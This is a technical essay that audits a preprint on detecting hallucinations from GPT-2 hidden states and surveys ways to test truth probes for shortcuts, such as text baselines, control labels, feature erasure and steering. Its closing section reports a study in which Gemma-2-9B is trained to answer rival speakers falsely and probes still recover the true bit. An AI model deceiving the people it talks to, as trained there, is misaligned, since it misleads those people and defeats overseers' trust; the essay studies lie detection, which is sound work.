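The October 2025 preprint *The Geometry of Truth*, by Mir, proposes Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics (LSD), which uses contrastive projection heads to detect hallucinations from the hidden states of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Mir hypothesises that the hidden states of a true statement move towards a fixed representation of its meaning as they pass through the layers, while those of a false statement drift away. The reported separation between true and false statements is very wide, but the preprint's figures don't show how much of it comes from GPT-2's hidden states.

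### From a sentence to a prediction

One of Mir's factual examples is "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". Its hallucinated partner gives 150°C instead. LSD processes such a sentence as follows:

1. GPT-2 processes the sentence, and LSD averages the hidden states over the tokens. This gives 13 vectors, one per layer.
2. MiniLM, a six-layer network that Mir calls the "truth encoder", computes the sentence embedding.
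3. The two projection heads map the 13 vectors and the sentence embedding into a shared space.
4. The cosine similarity between the two heads' outputs is the alignment at that layer. Training applies the squared cosine loss to it, with a margin of 0.2.
5. LSD summarises the 13 alignments by their final, mean and maximum values, by the gain from the first layer to the last, and by the "convergence layer", where alignment peaks. It also measures velocity (how far the vector moves between one layer and the next) and acceleration (how that movement changes).
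6. A logistic regression predicts the label from these summaries.

Mir trained the heads on 800 samples and kept 200 for validation. Training took about 11 minutes on a single T4, a modest graphics processor.

The 1,000 samples, 484 factual and 516 hallucinated, combine TruthfulQA answers with synthetic pairs like the one about water. It is unclear how many came from each source, because Mir gives the same counts for the TruthfulQA subset alone and describes the synthetic data as another 1,000 pairs.

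### The reported results

Mir reports these averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Measure | Factual | Hallucinated | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final alignment | 0.855 ± 0.089 | −0.285 ± 0.312 | 2.87 |
| Mean alignment | 0.598 ± 0.142 | −0.213 ± 0.298 | 2.93 |
| Maximum alignment | 0.912 ± 0.067 | 0.104 ± 0.276 | 2.97 |
| Alignment gain | 0.198 ± 0.156 | −0.089 ± 0.223 | 1.46 |
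| Convergence layer | 8.2 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 2.8 | 1.52 |
| Mean velocity | 0.263 ± 0.089 | 0.263 ± 0.091 | 0.01 |
| Direction consistency | 0.342 ± 0.198 | 0.342 ± 0.201 | 0.02 |

The logistic regression reaches an F1 of 0.92 and an AUROC of 0.96. A random forest and gradient boosting, which are more flexible classifiers, have lower F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.87. Mir concludes that the classes are linearly separable in the trained space.

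Mir also concludes that true and false statements move equally far between layers but in different directions, and that only true statements move consistently towards the truth embedding. The alignments fit this description, but direction consistency, the measure whose name best matches it, has the same average in both classes.

LSD has an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.891 for SelfCheckGPT, 0.864 for semantic entropy and 0.838 for a probe on GPT-2's final layer. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy judge an answer by sampling several answers from the model and checking whether they agree. GPT-2 didn't write the TruthfulQA answers, so this test probably doesn't suit them. The final-layer probe is a more useful comparison because it uses GPT-2's hidden states. But LSD also receives a sentence embedding from a second model, so its lead of 0.12 could come from that extra input.

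### What the truth encoder embeds

According to the preprint's formal definition, MiniLM embeds the statement itself, although the name "truth encoder" suggests that LSD compares the statement with a known fact. For "Water boils at 150°C at sea level", both heads therefore receive an encoding of the same false sentence, and LSD uses no outside fact to make its prediction. A low alignment means that the heads have learned to map the two encodings of such a sentence far apart. Any information that the statement is false has to come from GPT-2, MiniLM or the labelled training data.

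Mir's abstract calls the embeddings "ground-truth", which could also mean that the code embeds the correct answer. LSD would then compare each factual statement with itself, and this would reveal the label, as with the text control in *PARALLAX*. A deployed detector would also have no correct answer to embed.

Mir lists a public code repository with the training scripts, the trained heads and the synthetic data. The line of code that passes text to MiniLM would show which of the two readings is right. The rest of the audit assumes the formal definition.

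### The text head could carry the label alone

The loss depends only on the similarity between the outputs of the two heads. Suppose the hidden-state head returns the same vector u for every statement at every layer. The alignment is then

cos(u, g(e))

where e is the sentence embedding and g(e) is the output of the text head. Training can still lower the loss by moving g(e) towards u for factual texts and away from u for hallucinated ones. The text head then works as an ordinary classifier of sentence embeddings, and GPT-2 contributes nothing.

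In that case, all 13 layers would show the same separation, because each statement has only one sentence embedding. Mir reports a Cohen's d between 2.45 and 3.12 at every layer and takes this as a sign that the signal is present throughout GPT-2's computation. But the text head alone could produce this pattern, so the finding doesn't show that any of the signal comes from GPT-2.

Training also doesn't require the two heads to detect whether a hidden state and an embedding come from the same text, because in the training data they always do, for both factual and hallucinated samples.

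A hidden-state head that never varies would give an alignment gain of zero, and Mir reports gains that differ between the classes. A small change to the argument accounts for them. GPT-2's hidden states differ systematically from layer to layer, so a head can easily return one fixed vector for the first layer and another for the last, regardless of the statement. Suppose the heads produce these outputs in a space with three dimensions:

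- hidden-state head, first layer: (0.70, 0.71, 0)
- hidden-state head, final layer: (1, 0, 0)
- text head, factual statement: (0.89, 0, 0.46)
- text head, hallucinated statement: (−0.30, 0, 0.95)

All four vectors have a length of about 1, so the alignments are the dot products. The table compares these alignments with Mir's averages from a second evaluation, which used 500 samples. Mir's first-layer values are inferred by subtracting the reported gain from the final alignment.

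| | Factual | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, example | 0.62 | −0.21 |
| First layer, inferred from Mir | 0.61 | −0.21 |
| Final layer, example and Mir | 0.89 | −0.30 |

Three of the four example values match because the vectors were chosen to produce them, so only the fourth is a check. It shows that the first-layer alignment is about 70% of the final-layer alignment in both classes, as it would be if the hidden-state head ignored the statement. In the first set of results, the ratios differ more, at 77% and 69%.

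The same mechanism would explain the convergence layers. If every alignment grows in size with depth, positive alignments peak at the last layer and negative ones at the first, where they are closest to zero. In the 500-sample evaluation, the average convergence layer is 11.7 for factual statements and 3.0 for hallucinated ones. The early peak for hallucinations may only reflect the sign of their alignment, although Mir describes it as converging too soon and then diverging.

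The equal velocities also fit this explanation. If Mir computes velocity from the head's outputs, as the small velocities suggest, a head whose output doesn't depend on the statement would give both classes the same velocity. Velocity varies within each class, so the real head's output must depend on the statement somehow, but it could depend on length or topic and not on the label.

The loss would be just as low if the text head were constant and the hidden-state head separated the classes, so none of this proves that the text head separates them. The published averages cannot distinguish the two cases. It is plausible that the text head does, because classifiers often do well with embeddings alone. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.99 for detection in embedding space, on standard benchmarks with hallucinations written by a language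 model. The text head also has direct access to the cues in TruthfulQA's wording, such as the more frequent negations in true answers.

### Separation before GPT-2 has computed anything

The first of Mir's 13 "layers" is probably GPT-2's input, because common software for running the model returns the input vectors along with the outputs of its 12 layers.

For each token, the input vector is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Averaging over the sentence gives the average token vector plus the average position vector, and the second part depends only on the number of tokens. Word order disappears completely. Consider these two sentences:

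- "The sun is larger than the moon"
- "The moon is larger than the sun"

The sentences contain the same tokens, so their averages are identical at this stage, although only one sentence is true. A hidden-state head couldn't separate them using these averages, whatever its size.

Yet Mir reports a Cohen's d of 2.45 at the first layer. If both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96, the same as LSD's headline result. The averages in the table above also imply a large gap between the classes at the first layer, 0.82 compared with 1.19 at the last. If the first layer is the input, about 70% of the final gap exists before GPT-2 has combined information from different words.

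A collection of words can still carry some information about truth. Token vectors reflect which words appear in similar contexts, so a head might detect that "Paris" and "France" belong together. It might also memorise from the training data that "water" and "150" go with the false label. MiniLM does process word order and may have learned some facts. But Mir's hypothesis is about how the hidden states develop through the network, and in none of these cases would the separation at the first layer come from GPT-2 computing whether a statement is true.

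### Results that include the training data

Mir trained the heads on 800 of the 1,000 samples but reports the main F1 and AUROC for all 1,000. Unless Mir trained separate heads for each test fold, which the paper doesn't describe, the heads were evaluated mostly on their own training data.

Mir also mentions cross-validation, but this would not solve the problem if it covered only the final logistic regression. A head that has memorised the training labels gives high alignments to factual training statements and low alignments to hallucinated ones. The logistic regression then recovers the labels from the alignments, even for statements in its test fold.

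The heads did much worse on the validation data. Their loss was about 0.33, only slightly below the 0.36 of a constant head, and their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was about 0.73.

The reported alignments imply a far lower loss. For factual texts, the final alignment averages 0.855 with a standard deviation of 0.089, so the average loss is

(1 − 0.855)² + 0.089² = 0.029

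For hallucinated texts, the average loss is about 0.031 if their alignments follow a bell curve. The mean of the losses for factual and hallucinated texts is 0.03, less than a tenth of the validation loss. This calculation uses only the last layer, while training covered all layers. The mean alignments instead imply a loss of about 0.11, still a third of the reported value. A threshold halfway between the two final alignments would also give a balanced accuracy of about 0.98 rather than 0.73.

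Memorisation would reconcile many of these figures. Suppose the method classifies 97% of the training samples correctly and 73% of the validation samples. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is then

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.92

Mir's precision and recall also imply an accuracy of 0.92. This agreement shows that the headline result is compatible with heads that misclassify more than a quarter of new statements. It doesn't prove that this happened, because the 97% was chosen to fit and the balanced accuracy may come from a different decision rule.

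The results that Mir calls unsupervised depend on the labels too. K-means groups data without using labels, and its clusters match the true and false labels with an accuracy of 0.89. But the features it groups come from projection heads that were already trained with labels to separate true samples from false ones.

### Which data the tables describe

Mir's t-statistics and effect sizes give a rough check on the number of samples. For two groups of equal size, the total is about 4(t/d)². In the first set of results, the final alignment has t = 18.72 and d = 2.868, which gives about 170 samples. That matches neither the full 1,000 samples nor the 200 for validation. For the second evaluation, the formula gives about 480, close to the 500 that Mir states. The first set of results probably comes from a subset that the preprint doesn't identify.

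Its reported effect size for the final alignment, d = 2.87, is also inconsistent with the averages beside it. The two class means differ by 1.14. Even if both classes had the larger standard deviation, 0.312, d would be 3.65. With each class's own standard deviation and classes of equal size, it would be about 5. The reported d is smaller than the averages imply, so it doesn't exaggerate the separation, but at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

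A plot of alignment by layer is inconsistent with both sets of results. According to its caption, alignment in the middle layers is about −0.15 for factual statements and about −0.20 for hallucinated ones. If these were typical alignments during training, the factual texts alone would make the loss at least (1 + 0.15)²/2 = 0.66, which is twice the reported validation loss and higher than a constant similarity could give. The plot could come from untrained heads or a different version of the method, though nothing in the preprint suggests either.

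The ablations, in which Mir removes one part of the method at a time, raise similar questions:

| Configuration | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.922 | 0.959 |
| Without the alignment projection | 0.734 | 0.812 |
| Without layer-wise analysis | 0.845 | 0.901 |
| Final layer only | 0.784 | 0.846 |
| Without velocity and acceleration | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| Without statistical testing | 0.908 | 0.947 |

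Using only the final layer lowers the result to 0.846, which Mir takes as evidence that following a statement across layers matters. But a d of 2.87 at the final layer corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98 for normal distributions with equal variance. Mir also reports correlations above 0.98 between the final, mean and maximum alignments, so the mean and maximum should add little to the final alignment. The final-layer version may have used retrained heads or different features, so the comparison may change more than the number of layers.

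Removing the statistical tests should have no effect, because a t-test between two classes doesn't change a classifier's predictions. Removing them could matter if Mir used them to select features. If that selection used all 1,000 labels, test data would also have influenced the result that way.

Removing the alignment projection has the largest effect, a drop from 0.959 to 0.812, as one would expect under Mir's hypothesis. But this presumably removes the sentence embedding as well, since LSD uses it only in the alignment. The drop is therefore equally compatible with a text head that carries most of the signal.

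Two smaller errors suggest that nobody checked the tables against one another. Mir defines a composite score as the average of F1 and AUROC. For the logistic regression this average should be 0.940, but the text gives 0.920. The table comparing LSD with other detectors is labelled as a TruthfulQA result, but its LSD scores are the same as those for the mixed dataset.

### The robustness claims

Mir makes three claims about robustness: that performance is consistent across models from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, that accuracy stays above 85% on factual questions from outside the training domain, and that paraphrasing and changes of style have little effect on LSD. The preprint contains no data for any of them. It names no dataset for the out-of-domain questions, gives no examples of the paraphrases, and describes no target model other than the 117-million-parameter GPT-2.

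The claim about new domains is especially hard to accept, because 85% is higher than the balanced accuracy of 0.73 on validation data from the training domains. It also conflicts with results from related methods. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, detection in embedding space fell to an AUROC of 0.50 across domains, and the class-separating directions from different domains were nearly orthogonal. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion about different tasks in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, and the mean shifts that Lee and colleagues compared across datasets were also nearly orthogonal. LSD might be an exception, but that would be more surprising than its headline score and would need a separate table of results to support it.

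Testing a claim about paraphrases and style requires data in which only the wording changes. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* takes a similar approach, using a synthetic dataset that varies distinct properties of the output to find out which ones affect geometric scores.

### Three runs that would settle most of this

With 11 minutes of training per run, each of the following experiments would take about an hour.

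One way to test whether the heads generalise is to retrain both of them, along with the logistic regression, in each round of five-fold cross-validation, keeping all versions of a fact in the same fold. If the F1 stays near 0.92, the heads have learned something that carries over to new statements. If accuracy falls to about 0.73, the headline result mostly reflects memorised training data.

A **hidden-state shuffle** gives each test statement the 13 hidden-state vectors of another, randomly chosen statement, but leaves its sentence embedding and label unchanged. The AUROC will hardly change if the label information comes from the text head, but will fall to about 0.5 if it comes from the hidden-state head, because the hidden states now belong to a statement with an unrelated label. A value in between would suggest that both heads contribute. Shuffling the sentence embeddings instead should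 give the opposite pattern.

You can test the text head alone by replacing the hidden-state head's output with one fixed vector, then retraining the text head with the same loss and folds. The resulting AUROC shows what LSD can achieve without GPT-2. If the full method scores 0.80 on new statements and the text head alone scores 0.79, GPT-2's hidden states add 0.01. If the text head alone scores 0.55, most of the signal comes from GPT-2.

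In the last case, it would also be worth training the hidden-state head on each layer separately, with the text head's output held fixed. The average of the input vectors depends only on the statement's words and length, so the result can be evidence of something GPT-2 computes only if a later layer scores clearly higher than the input layer.

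## Testing for shortcuts on the same dataset

Once a head separates true from false statements, a researcher can look for shortcuts without writing new statements. The checks that need the least compute use only the text and the stored hidden states, and take minutes. The one that needs the most alters the hidden states while the language model generates text.

### Splits by fact and by topic

The first check is nested cross-validation on held-out facts and topics, with the head retrained in every fold. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses five outer folds, three inner folds and three repetitions, and keeps all answers to a prompt in one fold.

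Splitting statements at random can distort the test score. Having paraphrases of the same statement in both training and test data raises the score, but separating the two statements of a minimal pair can lower it. Suppose "The French Revolution began in 1789" is in the training data and the same sentence with 1812 is in the test data. A word-count classifier learns to associate "French" and "Revolution" with true statements, so it scores the false test sentence too high. If such a classifier has an AUROC clearly below 0.5, the split has probably separated minimal pairs.

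Keeping prompts together isn't always enough. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, two language models had to name the official identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The same identifier could appear in both training and test data. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.98, possibly in part by recognising ones from the training data.

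Even a clean split cannot reveal a cue that all the topics share. *The Truth Was Never Gone* analyses the extreme case, in which a rival feature agrees with truth on every statement in the dataset, so no held-out sample from that dataset can distinguish the two.

### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives only text, without the hidden states. It should use the same folds as the head and receive all the text that the language model processed, including any instructions. In one dataset that von Klinski and colleagues built, false answers always came with a role-play instruction and true ones never did, so the instruction alone revealed the label. They corrected this by placing both kinds of answer after the same role-play instruction.

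The simplest baseline is length, measured in words. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) tested how well length detects hallucinations in a model's own answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and refusals counted as hallucinations. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets for length and for some of the other detectors tested, none of which needs labelled training data.

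| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of those lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between samples) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (variation in hidden states between samples) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
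| eRank (number of dimensions the hidden states occupy) | 0.678 | 0.697 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer. The length of a single answer came within 0.01 of eRank for both models and beat perplexity by 0.06 for Mistral. The best length measure beats semantic entropy in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset and equals it in another, so Janiak and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that length statistics rival or exceed semantic entropy. For a head that processes one answer at a time, the fair comparison is the first row, because the other two length measures require ten samples. The standard deviation of the lengths may also partly measure how much the samples disagree.

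Janiak and colleagues suggest that detectors such as Eigenscore, which correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, may mainly measure length. The correlation alone doesn't establish this. For Llama, perplexity correlates with length at 0.84, but its AUROC is 0.11 higher than length's, so perplexity probably contains other information about correctness.

Answer length can also affect the labels. Many papers label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. If an answer of n words contains a three-word reference in full, its precision is 3/n and its recall is 1, so its score is 6/(n + 3). A correct answer of 18 words would therefore be labelled a hallucination. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, with no examples in the prompt, eRank scored 0.925 with ROUGE labels but 0.678 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. GPT-4o-mini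 agreed with human raters much better than ROUGE did, although it may also have a length bias.

**Word counts.** A stronger baseline is a logistic regression on how often each word, or each short sequence of words or characters, occurs in a text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained this and similar classifiers on the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. Accuracy was 0.46 for statements about cities and 0.62 for common claims, where guessing gives 0.50. For statements that one number is larger than another, it was 0.99. Few numbers in such a dataset exceed ninety-something, so a statement containing "than ninety" is probably false. A classifier that weighs the number words is crudely comparing the numbers, so this cue is not arbitrary.

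Another baseline is a logistic regression on embeddings from an unrelated sentence encoder, such as MiniLM, which can use meaning as well as wording. A high score is harder to interpret than one from word counts, because the encoder may have learned facts during training. A stronger encoder isn't always a stronger baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, and compared them with baselines that used word sequences or the encoder E5. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the text baselines were correct about 62% of the time and the probes 79%.

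One test is to train a classifier on the question without the answer. If every question has one true and one false answer, the classifier gives both the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Any other result indicates an error in the code. When the language model writes its own answers, however, the classifier can predict which ones will be wrong, because some questions are harder. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did. The hidden states still carried some signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

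*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, which is within the variation between folds. The reported baselines should therefore include one based on the question, and AUROC should also be reported for comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question, where the model gave both.

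### What a match or a lead means

Suppose a paper reports the following results on 100 true and 100 false held-out statements. The numbers are invented.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection head on hidden states | 0.93 |
| Length | 0.61 |
| Word counts | 0.88 |
| Unrelated sentence encoder | 0.91 |

Two very different heads could produce this table, each with an AUROC of 0.93. One might use the same words as the baseline plus a few weaker cues, while the other might ignore wording and use a noisy representation of truth. The table therefore doesn't establish that the head has learned wording, which is what Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude when a detector only matches their text control.

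A probe can learn a more general signal even from datasets on which a text baseline does well. Within both the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets, a text baseline is 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's score there is weak evidence that it learned anything beyond wording. Yet when Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the two datasets together, the probes were 97% accurate on Spanish-English translations. Garg's text baseline, trained on the same statements, was 49% accurate on the translations. Combining the datasets may have helped, because a high number after "than" tends to mean that a "larger than" statement is false but a "smaller than" statement is true.

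Beating the baseline doesn't show that the head learned truth either. The baseline covers only the cues its features can express, and the hidden states may encode those cues more accurately. They also contain information about things other than wording and truth, such as the model's uncertainty. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts where a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, beat a word-frequency baseline by 0.11. Its lead over a baseline fitted to the model's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

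Combining the hidden-state score with a baseline is more informative than comparing the two. Li and colleagues first train a classifier on everything available outside the hidden states: the answer, its form and text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities. They then add the hidden-state score and measure the gain in AUROC. On the identifier task, the gain was only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions it was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, although the hidden states alone did worse there than on the identifier task. Llama's multiple-choice gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also received the full response.

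In the invented example, combining the head's score with the word-count score would raise the AUROC to about 0.97 if the two scores were independent within each class and followed bell curves of equal width. If the AUROC stays at 0.93, the head's score already captures the useful information in the word counts. That would be evidence, though not proof, that the head uses wording.

The size of the test set also limits what we can conclude. If the errors of two methods correlate at 0.6, the head's lead of 0.02 over the encoder has a standard error of about 0.018, so it may be due to chance. The head's lead of 0.05 over word counts is about 2.5 standard errors. The table therefore supports the conclusion that the head separates the classes well, that an ordinary encoder does so almost as well, and that length alone doesn't explain the result. It doesn't establish whether the head detects truth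 or wording. Garg reaches a similar conclusion about published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which are 94% to 98% accurate, compared with 92% to 98% for a text classifier.

### Control labels and selectivity

Control labels test whether a head can memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), for probes that predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an older language model. They assigned every distinct word a random part of speech, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

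| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 intermediate units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but it memorises far more. Selectivity improved with fewer units, fewer training examples or the right amount of weight decay, but not reliably with dropout. This check would be especially useful for Mir's heads, which are about as large as this network and rely mainly on dropout and short training.

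For true and false statements, researchers can toss a coin for each fact to decide whether to keep its labels or swap "true" and "false" for all versions of that fact. They then train and test the head with the usual folds. The AUROC should be close to 0.5, because the coin tosses for different facts are independent. A clearly higher value indicates that versions of a fact have leaked between training and test data. To measure memorisation instead, researchers can deliberately split each fact's paraphrases between the training and test data.

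Shuffling the labels statement by statement is a weaker test for leakage. It gives paraphrases unrelated labels, so recognising a paraphrase no longer helps and the AUROC is 0.5 even with a faulty split. The 0.500 that Lee and colleagues report for shuffled labels therefore doesn't rule out leakage between answers to the same question, unless they kept the labels of equivalent answers together. Shuffling by statement can still catch a procedure that produces high scores from arbitrary labels. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes with random labels averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 across layers in three vision-language models, whereas probes for the presence of a real image peaked at 0.99 or higher.

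Random labels can't expose a shortcut, because a shortcut correlates with the real labels and not with the random ones. If every false answer is longer than every true one, a head that measures only length has an AUROC of 1 with the real labels and 0.5 with the control labels, the same as a perfect truth detector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes the target property, but this holds only if no other property predicts the labels.

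Shuffling labels within groups can measure the effect of one suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from different positions in a model's reasoning, where position itself helped to predict the label. The paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept position as predictive as before but removed the link between other features and the labels. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The same method can test for length by shuffling labels only among statements with the same word count. A head trained on these shuffled labels can still learn length, so its AUROC measures how much length contributes.

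Researchers also disagree about what control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for the original control task only memorises, so the task may not resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on control labels although the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing heads of different sizes on the same hidden states.

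### Removing a known feature

If length is a suspect, the researcher can remove it from the hidden states and retrain the head. The simplest method is regression. For each number h in the hidden state, fit a straight line that predicts it from length z on the training data, then subtract the part that depends on length:

h′ = h − b(z − z̄), where b = Cov(h, z)/Var(z)

Here z̄ is the average length. This requires the length of every test statement, which is easy to obtain. Other features, such as the topic or the author of a text, may be unknown at test time. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs the feature only while fitting:

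1. Whiten the hidden states.
2. Find the part of each state that lies along directions correlated with the feature.
3. Convert that part back to the original coordinates and subtract it.

Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the feature with a lower average loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this is true exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. Removing the mean shift, as Lee and colleagues did, has the same effect.

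If the retrained head scores about as well as before, it can do so without linear information about length. But the hidden states may still encode length nonlinearly. Suppose one number in the hidden state is always 0 for short statements, and +1 or −1 equally often for long ones. Its average is 0 for both groups, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, and a two-layer head can compute its absolute value to separate long statements from short ones perfectly.

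*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score may still partly rank statements by length after erasure. If three long statements score −1, −1 and 2 and three short ones all score 0, both averages are 0, but the short statement scores higher in two thirds of the long-short pairs. The paper also distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class, since a feature can disappear overall and still be detectable among the true statements. A practical test is to train a network as large as the head to predict length from the edited hidden states. If it succeeds, the erasure is incomplete.

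Removing a surface cue can also remove information about truth. In the earlier constructed example, the truth feature averages ±0.5 and the surface cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, which gives the cue and the label a correlation of 0.9. Regressing out the cue therefore subtracts 0.45 from the truth feature's average of 0.5 wherever the cue and the label agree, leaving 0.05. The retrained head's AUROC falls from 0.96 to about 0.55. A researcher might conclude that the hidden states contained almost nothing but the surface cue, although the truth feature alone would have scored 0.76.

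One remedy is to include both the cue and the label in the regression, but subtract only the part due to the cue. With enough data, this would leave the truth feature intact. The estimate depends heavily on the 5% of statements where cue and label disagree, so it can be poor in a small dataset. SPLINCE instead removes a feature while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task label. This avoids some of the damage to the truth feature, but also preserves any other cue that correlates with the label. A large drop in performance after removal is therefore ambiguous.

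### Changing the direction during generation

An intervention tests whether the language model's output responds to what the head detects. For a linear head, the researcher subtracts the head's average output for false statements from its average output for true ones, then multiplies the difference by the transpose of the head's weight matrix to get a direction in the space of hidden states. A two-layer head has no single direction, so the researcher computes one for each hidden state from the gradient of the head's score.

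With d as the direction rescaled to length 1, there are two ways to change a hidden state h while the model generates each token:

- add the direction: h + αd, where α sets the strength
- remove the direction: h − (h·d)d

The comparison should include several random directions, with the hidden states changed by the same amount along each. If changes along the learned direction affect accuracy more than changes along the random ones, later layers respond to something along the learned direction. Text-only baselines cannot provide this evidence, but the response need not involve truth. As in the pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction that makes negations more likely can raise a TruthfulQA score.

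Confidence is another possible explanation. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Gemma models in which changing a direction for verbal confidence affected how often the models declined to answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After the intervention it declines 30 of them, including 25 it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining 70 rises to 55/70, or 79%, although no answer has changed from false to true. *Not One Belief* also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction for stated confidence was nearly at right angles to the direction of a probe for accuracy.

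Finding no effect is also ambiguous, because a model may represent truth at a layer without using it for the output in question. An increase in accuracy would be more convincing if it were equally large for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and if answer length and the number of refusals stayed the same.

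## Testing where truth and the suspected shortcut disagree

If a suspected shortcut agrees with truth throughout a dataset, a researcher can't tell which of the two a projection head learned by testing it on held-out statements from that dataset. The researcher needs statements for which the shortcut and truth predict different answers. A confounder set consists entirely of such statements.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes an early version of this test, in which Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated statements. Negation can make truth disagree with close association, since "Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France are closely associated.

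In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues added distractors, which are features unrelated to the correct answer, such as a random word after each question. They found that probes trained without labels could pick up the distractor instead of the truth. A head that follows a random distractor scores about 0.5 for truth, so the researcher also has to score it against the distractor to see what it learned.

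### Building the set and reading the score

The two negated statements about the French Revolution used earlier form a small confounder set for likelihood. They match in length and negation, but the false one is probably more likely as text, so a head that tracks likelihood would rank it above the true one.

The general procedure is as follows:

1. Choose one suspect, such as length or likelihood, and confirm that it agrees with the label in the training data.
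2. Write pairs in which the suspect points the other way, and keep every other known cue equal or balanced.
3. Measure the reversal. For likelihood, compute the log probability of both members of each pair.
4. Write a companion set in the same format in which the suspect agrees with truth. If the head does badly on both sets, the unfamiliar format is a likelier cause than the suspect.
5. Fix the head, its layer and the sign of its score before testing. For a projection head, the score could be the output's similarity to the average training output for true statements minus its similarity to the average for false ones.

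An AUROC near 1 on the confounder set means the head ranks statements by truth, or by some other cue that still agrees with truth there. A value near 0 means it ranks them by the suspected shortcut, or by another cue whose correlation with truth is also reversed in that set. A value of 0.5 can mean that the head uses neither truth nor the shortcut, or that their effects cancel out.

The companion set helps interpret intermediate AUROCs on the confounder set. Suppose a head's score is the sum of a truth part, a shortcut part and normally distributed noise. The two parts reinforce each other on the companion set and oppose each other on the confounder set. If the AUROCs are 0.96 and 0.30, the Cohen's d values are 2.48 and −0.74. Truth contributes half their sum, 0.87, and the shortcut contributes half their difference, 1.61. The truth part alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73, so a head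 that scores 0.30 on a confounder set can still contain a fair amount of information about truth.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines the problem with a simple game. The system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. A speaker then asks for the bit. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

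On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are equal, so fitting a probe to either is the same calculation. On rival trials, they are always opposite, so when a probe fitted only on ally trials is scored against each label, the two AUROCs must add up to 1.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards chosen outputs) to answer every rival falsely. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit over three training runs. The same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together recovered the true bit from the same hidden states with an AUROC of 1.000, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

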